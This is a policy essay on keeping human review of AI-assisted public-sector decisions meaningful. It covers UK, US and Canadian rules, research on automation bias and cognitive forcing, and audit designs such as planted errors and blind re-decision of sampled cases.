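Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened its limits on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) described the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy. An agency may now fully automate a significant decision, but stricter conditions apply if it uses sensitive data, such as health information in a disability claim.

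Article 22C requires an agency to tell people about a significant decision, hear their side, bring in a person if they ask for one and let them challenge the outcome, but only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel provision for law enforcement, now uses the same test.

If the office openly lets software refuse Maria's claim, Article 22C requires it to tell her about the decision and offer her a person to talk to. If a caseworker really reviews the refusal, she loses those rights but keeps any ordinary right of appeal. If the caseworker only presses a key, she still has the Article 22C rights in law, but an office that calls the key press a review has no reason to mention them. To claim them, she would have to show that the caseworker did not really review the refusal, and the office holds the records.

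The ICO's draft guidance makes such a claim easier. Under it, a reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, consider the relevant data, have the discretion and authority to alter the outcome, and be trained to understand the system's logic and limits. The reviewer has to do this for every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the person took part, and it does not count only entering data as human involvement.

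By these criteria, HMRC's defence that staff suspended child benefit by hand looks incomplete, because staff did so before anyone had checked the pay records. The new rules were not yet in force in 2025, but if HMRC repeated the rollout today, a parent could at least argue that staff had not considered the relevant data.

Another part of the draft may exclude simple systems. In the ICO's view, software makes a decision only if it assesses personal details in some way, not if it applies a rule that people fixed in advance. Its example is a shop's software that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. An agency might argue that refusing everyone with a payslip over 1,500 euros is similar. The guidance lists the refusal of a benefit as a significant decision, but its social security example involves profiling, so it is unclear whether a plain income rule is covered. Such a rule can still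 do harm, as Maria's holiday payout shows.

None of this guidance is final. It will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A call for evidence on AI agents, which also feeds into the code, ran until 20 November (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026). A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's work on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In mid-November its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still called the guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". The draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

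LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance for London councils, likewise asks for review that is timely, meaningful and competent. It suggests that the duty to explain the logic of an automated decision may keep councils from making much use of their new freedom. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the wider law "patchy and confused" and warned that some people harmed by AI will have no redress. Open Rights Group's *MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* goes further and says there are no "effective and coherent mandatory rules". Articles 22A to 22D are mandatory, so the disagreement is about whether they work. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to parliament, has put automated decisions by public bodies on its programme.

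### What must an official find out?

British officials also have duties that are much older than AI and apply even when a person plays a real part in the decision. In a case reported in 1977, the newly elected council in Tameside wanted to keep its grammar schools instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. It had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to help. The education secretary ordered the council to follow the old plan, but he had not established whether it could select pupils without the teachers, and he lost the case. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

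Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty applies to officials who rely on AI advice. If the advice materially influences a decision, they should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much they have to find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the system. *AI in local decision making*, advice to councils from the law firm Browne Jacobson, also applies Tameside to the use of AI, and warns that an authority may struggle in court if it cannot explain the source and quality of its key inputs.

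On this view, Maria's caseworker could not defend the refusal just by saying she had read the summary. Her office would need some idea of how often the summaries leave out important facts. The Dutch city that considered its Avola errors too marginal to count would be in a weak position under a similar duty.

But courts apply the Tameside duty leniently. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that the authority decides how far to inquire, and that judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an official relies on a system, the less rational it is not to know how reliable it is. That seems right for a system that nobody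 has tested, but the standard would help less against an agency that has run and documented one superficial test.

Other old rules apply more directly to rubber-stamping. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, Sales (2025) recalled that an official may not hand over a power that parliament gave her, or apply a policy so rigidly that she refuses to listen. In a 1992 case, a home secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. Sales, who sits on the UK Supreme Court, thinks an official may lawfully use automated advice if she can show that her oversight was more than token, that she had the authority and competence to change the result, and that she considered all the relevant data.

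These tests cover some of the five conditions for meaningful review much better than others.

| Condition | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | ICO draft guidance | Sales's lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Can interpret the output and knows the system's limits | Takes the relevant data into account | Has considered all the relevant data |
| Time | "Support", which might include time | Review before the decision applies, but no minimum time | Not specified |
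| Competence | Competence and training | Training and qualifications | Competence to change the decision |
| Authority | Can disregard or reverse the output | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to change the decision |
| Incentive | Awareness of automation bias | Not specified | Attention to the organisation's structure and processes |

An agency can write authority and training into a manual fairly cheaply, but giving reviewers enough time means paying more in salaries. The legal tests are weakest on time and incentives, which are also what an adoption target is most likely to damage. A judge could still infer from a ten-second approval that the caseworker had not considered the payslips, but only if someone brought the case and obtained the log.

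The log may be hard to obtain. Sales notes that English courts reviewing government decisions ordinarily do not order agencies to disclose documents, hear witnesses or admit expert evidence. Claimants have short deadlines and may need confidential code that is expensive to analyse. It is also unsettled whether they would have to prove the whole system is flawed. Sales also has some sympathy for automation because it can apply a published policy consistently, which courts increasingly value.

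### Faster adoption with safeguards in Washington

US federal rules on AI in government come from the president's budget office, not from a privacy law. M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". It also requires them to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact uses and to stop using a system if they cannot properly reduce its risks.

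Each agency's chief AI officer has to promote AI adoption and also oversee compliance with the safeguards, including the process for deciding which uses are high-impact. The memo partly offsets the conflict between these duties by requiring an independent review before an agency accepts the risk of a high-impact use, but uses that aren't labeled high-impact don't get that review.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop the uses concerned. FedScoop contacted 28 of them and reported what it found in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended everything that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory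 showed that monitoring was unfinished and nobody had completed the independent review. At the State Department, two high-impact uses had no information about how people could appeal.

Some agencies reclassified AI uses as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it with two uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory. This may well have been correct, since an assistant that drafts emails does not decide anyone's benefits. But a general assistant can summarise a claim file as easily as an email, and a label attached to the tool would not change when an official started using it for claims.

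Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy reported one, which excused a document search tool from independent review, although the department did not classify the tool as high-impact. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had neither posted updated inventories nor responded to FedScoop. Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but it runs one of the most contested systems, an app that lets agents identify people from photographs of their faces. These departments may have had safeguards, but outsiders could not check without the inventories.

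In August the federal personnel office advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring fall outside the high-impact category, so the safeguards now cover less than they seemed to in April. Where the safeguards do apply, they include training, fail-safes and appeals, but an agency could list all of these in its inventory without knowing how many wrong outputs its staff let through.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so adding an official's signature does not take a system outside the rules. Departments first complete a questionnaire that assigns the system an impact level from I to IV. They score their own systems, but the answers are published, so others can dispute them. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. That requirement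 does not guarantee that the person has time to read the file. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave existing systems until 24 June 2026 to comply.

### Is a weak duty worse than none?

Ben Green surveyed 41 oversight policies and concluded, in a paper whose final version appeared in 2022, that such rules can do harm. Evidence shows that people are often bad at overseeing algorithms, and he argues that requiring oversight anyway gives the public a false sense of security. It also makes flawed systems easier to adopt, because officials can answer any objection by pointing to the person who checks the results, and it leaves that person to take the blame.

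The Home Office gave this kind of answer when a member of parliament asked how it was monitoring its asylum summaries. The American hiring guidance goes further and treats an official's promised review as the reason for dropping other safeguards.

Green would reverse the burden of proof, which is close to the opposite of adopting AI by default. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for the decision in question and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

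A fair objection to Green's proposal is that few agencies have proved that their ordinary caseworkers decide well. If only AI has to pass a test, claimants may keep waiting for slow, error-prone decisions while the agency gathers evidence. The proposal would be more even-handed if agencies measured their existing error rate in the same trial. Evidence about reviewers is also easier to gather than it sounds. For example, the Home Office could have tested reviewers on mock cases containing the faulty summaries it removed from its asylum pilot.

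Defenders of existing rules can reply that even a weak duty gives people something to enforce. If the law did not require human involvement, Uber's drivers could not have argued that the human involvement in their cases was symbolic. If a review was empty, a British claimant can claim her Article 22C rights or argue that the official unlawfully delegated the decision. Abolishing the duty because officials often fail to meet it would take away these arguments and leave the officials' workload unchanged.

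This reply is a persuasive reason to keep the duty, but a right to sue corrects few errors. If an agency's reviewers miss 3,000 wrong refusals in a year, one in 20 of the people refused appeals, and every appeal succeeds, the appeals correct 150 refusals and leave 2,850 in place. A ruling can do more if it changes the system for everyone, but Robodebt's managers complied with each tribunal decision and kept averaging other people's incomes. The Uber fine came four years after the last deactivation it punished, and the company is still contesting it.

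Green's argument is therefore stronger against using oversight to justify adopting a system than against requiring oversight at all. A legislature could keep the oversight requirement and the appeals that come with it, but refuse to accept a reviewer's presence as evidence that a system is safe.

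## Which designs keep review real when AI is the default?

No single design keeps human review real, because each restores only some of the five conditions reviewers need: information, time, competence, authority and incentive. Hiding the AI's answer until a caseworker has decided makes her look at the evidence, but gives her no more time to do it. A caseload limit gives her time, but doesn't guarantee she uses it to look for mistakes. Researchers have tested changes to the screen much more than changes to the office or the mandate, so there is little evidence for some of the most promising remedies.

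### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Maria's caseworker starts from the AI's recommendation to refuse the claim. The office could hide that recommendation until the caseworker has read the payslips and entered her own decision, then show it to her and let her revise her decision. She would have to open the original documents, and she would stay in practice at assessing claims.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's answers together with the image, while others had to enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answers. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI disagreed. But the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, and the group that saw its answers at once did marginally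 better.

Radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's took no longer than the other group. That may not hold in a benefits office. Both groups of radiologists had the X-ray in front of them, but a caseworker who now reads only the summary would need more time if she had to read the file.

Newer research also suggests that it matters whether people see an AI summary before or after the source material. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they were negative and came first, as in Maria's file. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion after seeing the summary.

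An agency could have a person and an AI decide each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, so nobody is asked to change their mind. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated this design in *Beyond AI advice*, using more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and rearrest. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, and in the pooled data it was more accurate by 4.45 percentage points.

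Decisions improved because tie-breakers used more of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, tie-breakers sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time, while people who received advice switched to the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, tie-breakers backed the person's answer in only 47 per cent of cases, while advised people kept their answer in 80 per cent. The tie-breaker design therefore made decisions more accurate overall but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, even though most governments promise that review will catch them.

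Berger and colleagues also give a simple formula for its accuracy. If *h* is the share of cases that each official gets right alone and *a* the share that the AI gets right, then:

accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h*² × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The three terms cover cases where the first official and the AI are both right, where the tie-breaker corrects the AI's mistake, and where the tie-breaker corrects the first official's mistake. If officials are right 90 per cent of the time and the AI 95 per cent, the combination is right in 98.1 per cent of cases. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the combination reaches 98.8 per cent, slightly less than the AI alone. The formula assumes that people and the AI make mistakes independently, but the tie-breakers' 47 per cent suggests that they find some of the same cases hard.

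The design also takes a lot of staff time, so an office that adopted AI to save caseworkers' time would save none. In the ten datasets, the first person had to decide every case without help, and between 22 and 49 per cent of cases needed a second person.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with professional radiologists, suggests a cheaper division of labour. Extra information about the case improved the radiologists' performance, but AI predictions did not on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can correct such mistakes, it is better to give each case either to a person or to the AI. For Maria's office, this would mean choosing which claims need a caseworker and giving her the full file for those.

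### Prompts and explanations

Psychologists call designs that interrupt automatic acceptance "cognitive forcing". The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was wrong about a quarter of the time, suggested an answer and explained it. Some participants saw this at once. Others had to answer first, click to request it or wait 30 seconds. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, the results were:

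| What participants saw | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% |
| Suggestion after forced reflection | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

Forced reflection helped when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, people chose the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forced reflection, 56 per cent with an immediate explanation and 42 per cent without AI. Since forced reflection helped when the AI was wrong but made little difference overall compared with an immediate explanation, participants who had to reflect probably made less use of the AI's good suggestions.

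*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later, less encouraging experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly on people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Assessing a patient is closer to casework than choosing a side dish is, so this failure should count for more than the earlier success.

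The wording of a prompt to reviewers may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with an error planted in three of the tasks. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, and others had to consider what would happen if a step changed. The assumptions group accepted fewer faulty drafts than the "what if" group, but neither did significantly better than people with no prompt. One adjusted analysis linked the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so an agency that chose a prompt by asking its staff might have picked the one that let more faulty drafts through.

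Explanations seem to help only when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. "Income above limit" doesn't make checking easier, because the caseworker still has to work out Maria's income. A list of every payment the system counted as regular income would restore the information the caseworker needs to spot the holiday payout in seconds, but only if the software reads the payslip's separate lines correctly.

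### Working conditions

A caseworker may notice a mistake and still not correct it. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) attribute Polish job counsellors' reluctance to correct the profiling tool partly to an ambiguous policy and to local managers who passed it on in their own way.

*How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska's 2025 study of the same job centres, also examines the conditions counsellors worked in, which better training would not have changed. Besides the very short interviews, the written justifications and the warning on the screen, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that counsellors often interviewed people in open-plan or shared offices, where an unemployed person might not want to mention debts or illness. Agencies that met efficiency targets received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses, and staff gave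 programme places to the people most likely to find work.

Equal paperwork would remove one of these pressures. If a caseworker has to justify rejecting the AI's recommendation, she should also have to justify accepting it, perhaps by naming the document that decided the case. In the invented office where ten reviewers have a combined 3,600 minutes a day, writing a 30-second note on each of 1,800 files would take 900 minutes, a quarter of their time. The office could instead require notes only for refusals, whatever the AI recommended. It would also have to stop staff from using a language model to write the notes, since a generated note wouldn't show what the caseworker had read.

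Minimum review times are simple to enforce, because software can lock the approval button for five minutes. But a caseworker with a daily target will open several files at once and wait. A caseload limit gives her a better incentive, because she gains nothing by hurrying. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, a caseworker with six hours for files can handle 18 a day. The drawback is a queue, and an applicant might wait months for a careful decision.

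Reviewers may not want to check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look at borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. They also wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. These workshops did not test accuracy, but they suggest that an office should find out where its system fails before telling staff to check everything.

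Staff who disagree with the system also need protection. An agency could forbid managers to count overrides in appraisals, require them to put any instruction to reverse an override in writing, and promise not to punish a reasoned decision that later turns out wrong. These rules would restore reviewers' authority and incentive to disagree for almost no money. But they could protect prejudiced overrides, like those of the Virginia judges who were more lenient with white defendants, so auditors should still look for patterns across many cases.

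Caseworkers often know which documents mislead people, but managers may not ask them. In *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, a report for the British think tank the Fabian Society, Otto and Donaghy (2026) surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA, a union for public service managers and professionals. Only 29 per cent had been consulted about AI at work, and 66 per cent wanted more say in how their department adopted it. Most (62 per cent) thought AI would improve their department's service. Asked what would help them introduce AI tools, 75 per cent chose training in the technology, 71 per cent clearer rules and 67 per cent more time outside their normal duties.

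These questions were about adopting AI, not overruling it, and union members in management may see things differently from junior caseworkers. But consultation requires few resources, and reviewers, too, need training, clear rules and time.

### An audit with planted errors

Airport security screeners face a similar problem because they look for weapons that almost never appear. Software therefore inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real bags and afterwards tells the screener that the threat was a test. The pictures are meant to keep screeners alert, and they show managers how many threats screeners miss.

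A benefits office could plant errors in the AI's output on real claims. In Maria's case, an auditor would change a correct summary so that it counted the payout as regular pay, then check whether the caseworker noticed. Software would have to hold every letter in the test until the auditor had restored the correct answer, so that no claimant was refused because of a planted error.

Suppose the office plants 200 errors among 10,000 files and its ten reviewers catch 60, a detection rate of 30 per cent. Another 200 errors might give a slightly different rate, so the office also needs a margin of uncertainty. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, and two standard errors either way give a range of roughly 24 to 36 per cent. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for proportions, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 24 to 37 per cent. The uncertainty is larger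 if a few reviewers made most of the catches.

The office can use the rate to estimate how many genuine errors got through. If reviewers corrected 90 genuine errors in the same 10,000 files, there were probably about 300 in total, so they missed about 210. The ends of the interval give a range of roughly 150 to 285 missed errors. The estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as genuine ones.

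A breakdown by type shows what to fix:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped date or amount | 50 | 35 |
| Important document left out of the summary | 50 | 12 |
| Wrong rule applied | 50 | 8 |
| One-off payment counted as regular income | 50 | 5 |

These reviewers are fairly good at catching typing errors and very poor at catching the mistake in Maria's file. The office could make the software flag any payslip well above the previous month's and send those claims to a specialist. It could also reopen recent refusals that involved a sudden rise in pay. Then it should plant another 200 errors. If reviewers catch 100 of them, the new interval for the catch rate is about 43 to 57 per cent, and the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

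Individual reviewers' scores are much less certain. If each of the ten sees 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches six has an interval of about 15 to 52 per cent, so it would be unfair to discipline her after one round. The audit should also include recommendations that auditors have confirmed are correct, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. If reviewers catch 30 per cent of errors but overturn 1 per cent of correct recommendations, review reduces the number of errors only when the system is wrong in more than about 3.2 per cent of cases.

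Staff may learn to recognise the tests. Invented claimants have no history of phone calls, test files may arrive on the same day each month, and colleagues will warn one another. A caseworker who phones an employer may discover that the claim is fake. Changing the AI's output on real claims avoids most of these clues, but the mistakes also have to be believable. Ghosh and colleagues instructed a language model to make particular kinds of mistakes, such as misreading what a task required, and checked the results by hand. An office could do the same, basing its errors on those that claimants have successfully appealed and changing them every round.

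### Deciding a sample again without the AI

Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch mistakes the auditors thought of. To find other mistakes, an office can pick finished cases at random and have a different official decide each one again from the original documents, without seeing the AI's output or the earlier decision. Where the two decisions differ, a senior colleague works out which was wrong.

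If reviewers find 20 wrong decisions in a sample of 400 cases, the estimated error rate is 5 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 8 per cent. At 30 minutes per case, the review takes 200 hours, or about 33 working days for one official who spends six hours a day on files. The office should sample refusals and grants separately, because a mixed sample may contain too few refusals to estimate their error rate well.

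The sample also shows when staff have learned to recognise planted errors. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of planted misread payouts but the second officials keep finding genuine ones that reviewers missed, the planted errors have become too easy to spot. Checking the sample preserves skill, provided that all caseworkers take turns instead of leaving it to a separate audit team. Checking a file cannot reveal a fact that is missing from it, so for some cases the second official should phone the claimant.

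### Limits in the mandate itself

A government could let software grant claims but allow only a person to refuse them. In the office with 1,800 files a day, reviewers have 2 minutes for each. If the AI recommends granting 1,500 of them and the office pays those at once, reviewers have 12 minutes for each of the other 300. Legislators would have to count a reduced award or a new condition as a refusal, or the software could still cut Maria's benefit. Some of the automatic grants would also be wrong. If 2 per cent are, the office makes 30 mistaken payments a day, and it would learn this only by checking a random sample of the grants.

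The Dutch tax administration's risk model worked much like this, but payments stopped while people waited, and officials knew that the model had flagged each file as suspicious. A one-sided rule therefore needs a limit on waiting time or a provisional payment. The office could also send caseworkers some claims that the software would have granted, so that they don't assume something is wrong with a file just because they received it.

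For people who already receive a benefit, the rule should forbid the agency to stop payments or demand money until a person has made inquiries. HMRC now gives parents a month to reply before it stops child benefit, but it can still treat silence as grounds for stopping. Under a stricter rule, an official would also have to check other evidence, such as pay or school records. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so four more weeks of payments cost about £180 if the family is ineligible. If half of 1,000 families were ineligible, the agency would risk overpaying about £90,000, some of which it could recover, and the other 500 families would keep their income. The inquiries might cost more than the overpayments.

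A mandate can also tie staffing to volume. If tests show that reviewers need 12 minutes to catch most errors, ten of them can review 300 refusals a day. If the system produces 600 a day, the agency has to hire ten more or release the files more slowly. Otto and Donaghy likewise argue that departments should spend on automation first and cut costs only once the new systems are stable. They warn that staff cuts can count as savings even when they leave a department less able to serve people. One civil servant in their survey described colleagues as "stretched so thin no-one is able to do their jobs properly".

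All these limits depend on someone checking whether they work. Green (2022) argues that an agency should have evidence that a form of human oversight works before it adopts the algorithm, and *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous assessment afterwards. A mandate could, for instance, lapse automatically if the whole 95 per cent interval for the detection rate falls below 50 per cent, as it does in the example where reviewers caught 60 of 200 errors. An outside auditor would have to run the test, because a manager who is judged on adopting AI quickly has a reason to plant easy errors.

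If the mandate lapsed, the office could still use AI, but its caseworkers could again start from the file without asking permission. Before letting it lapse, the auditor should compare the office's error rate with that of caseworkers who decide similar claims without AI. If those caseworkers make even more mistakes than the AI and its inattentive reviewers, claimants would be worse off without the mandate, and the agency should fix the review first.
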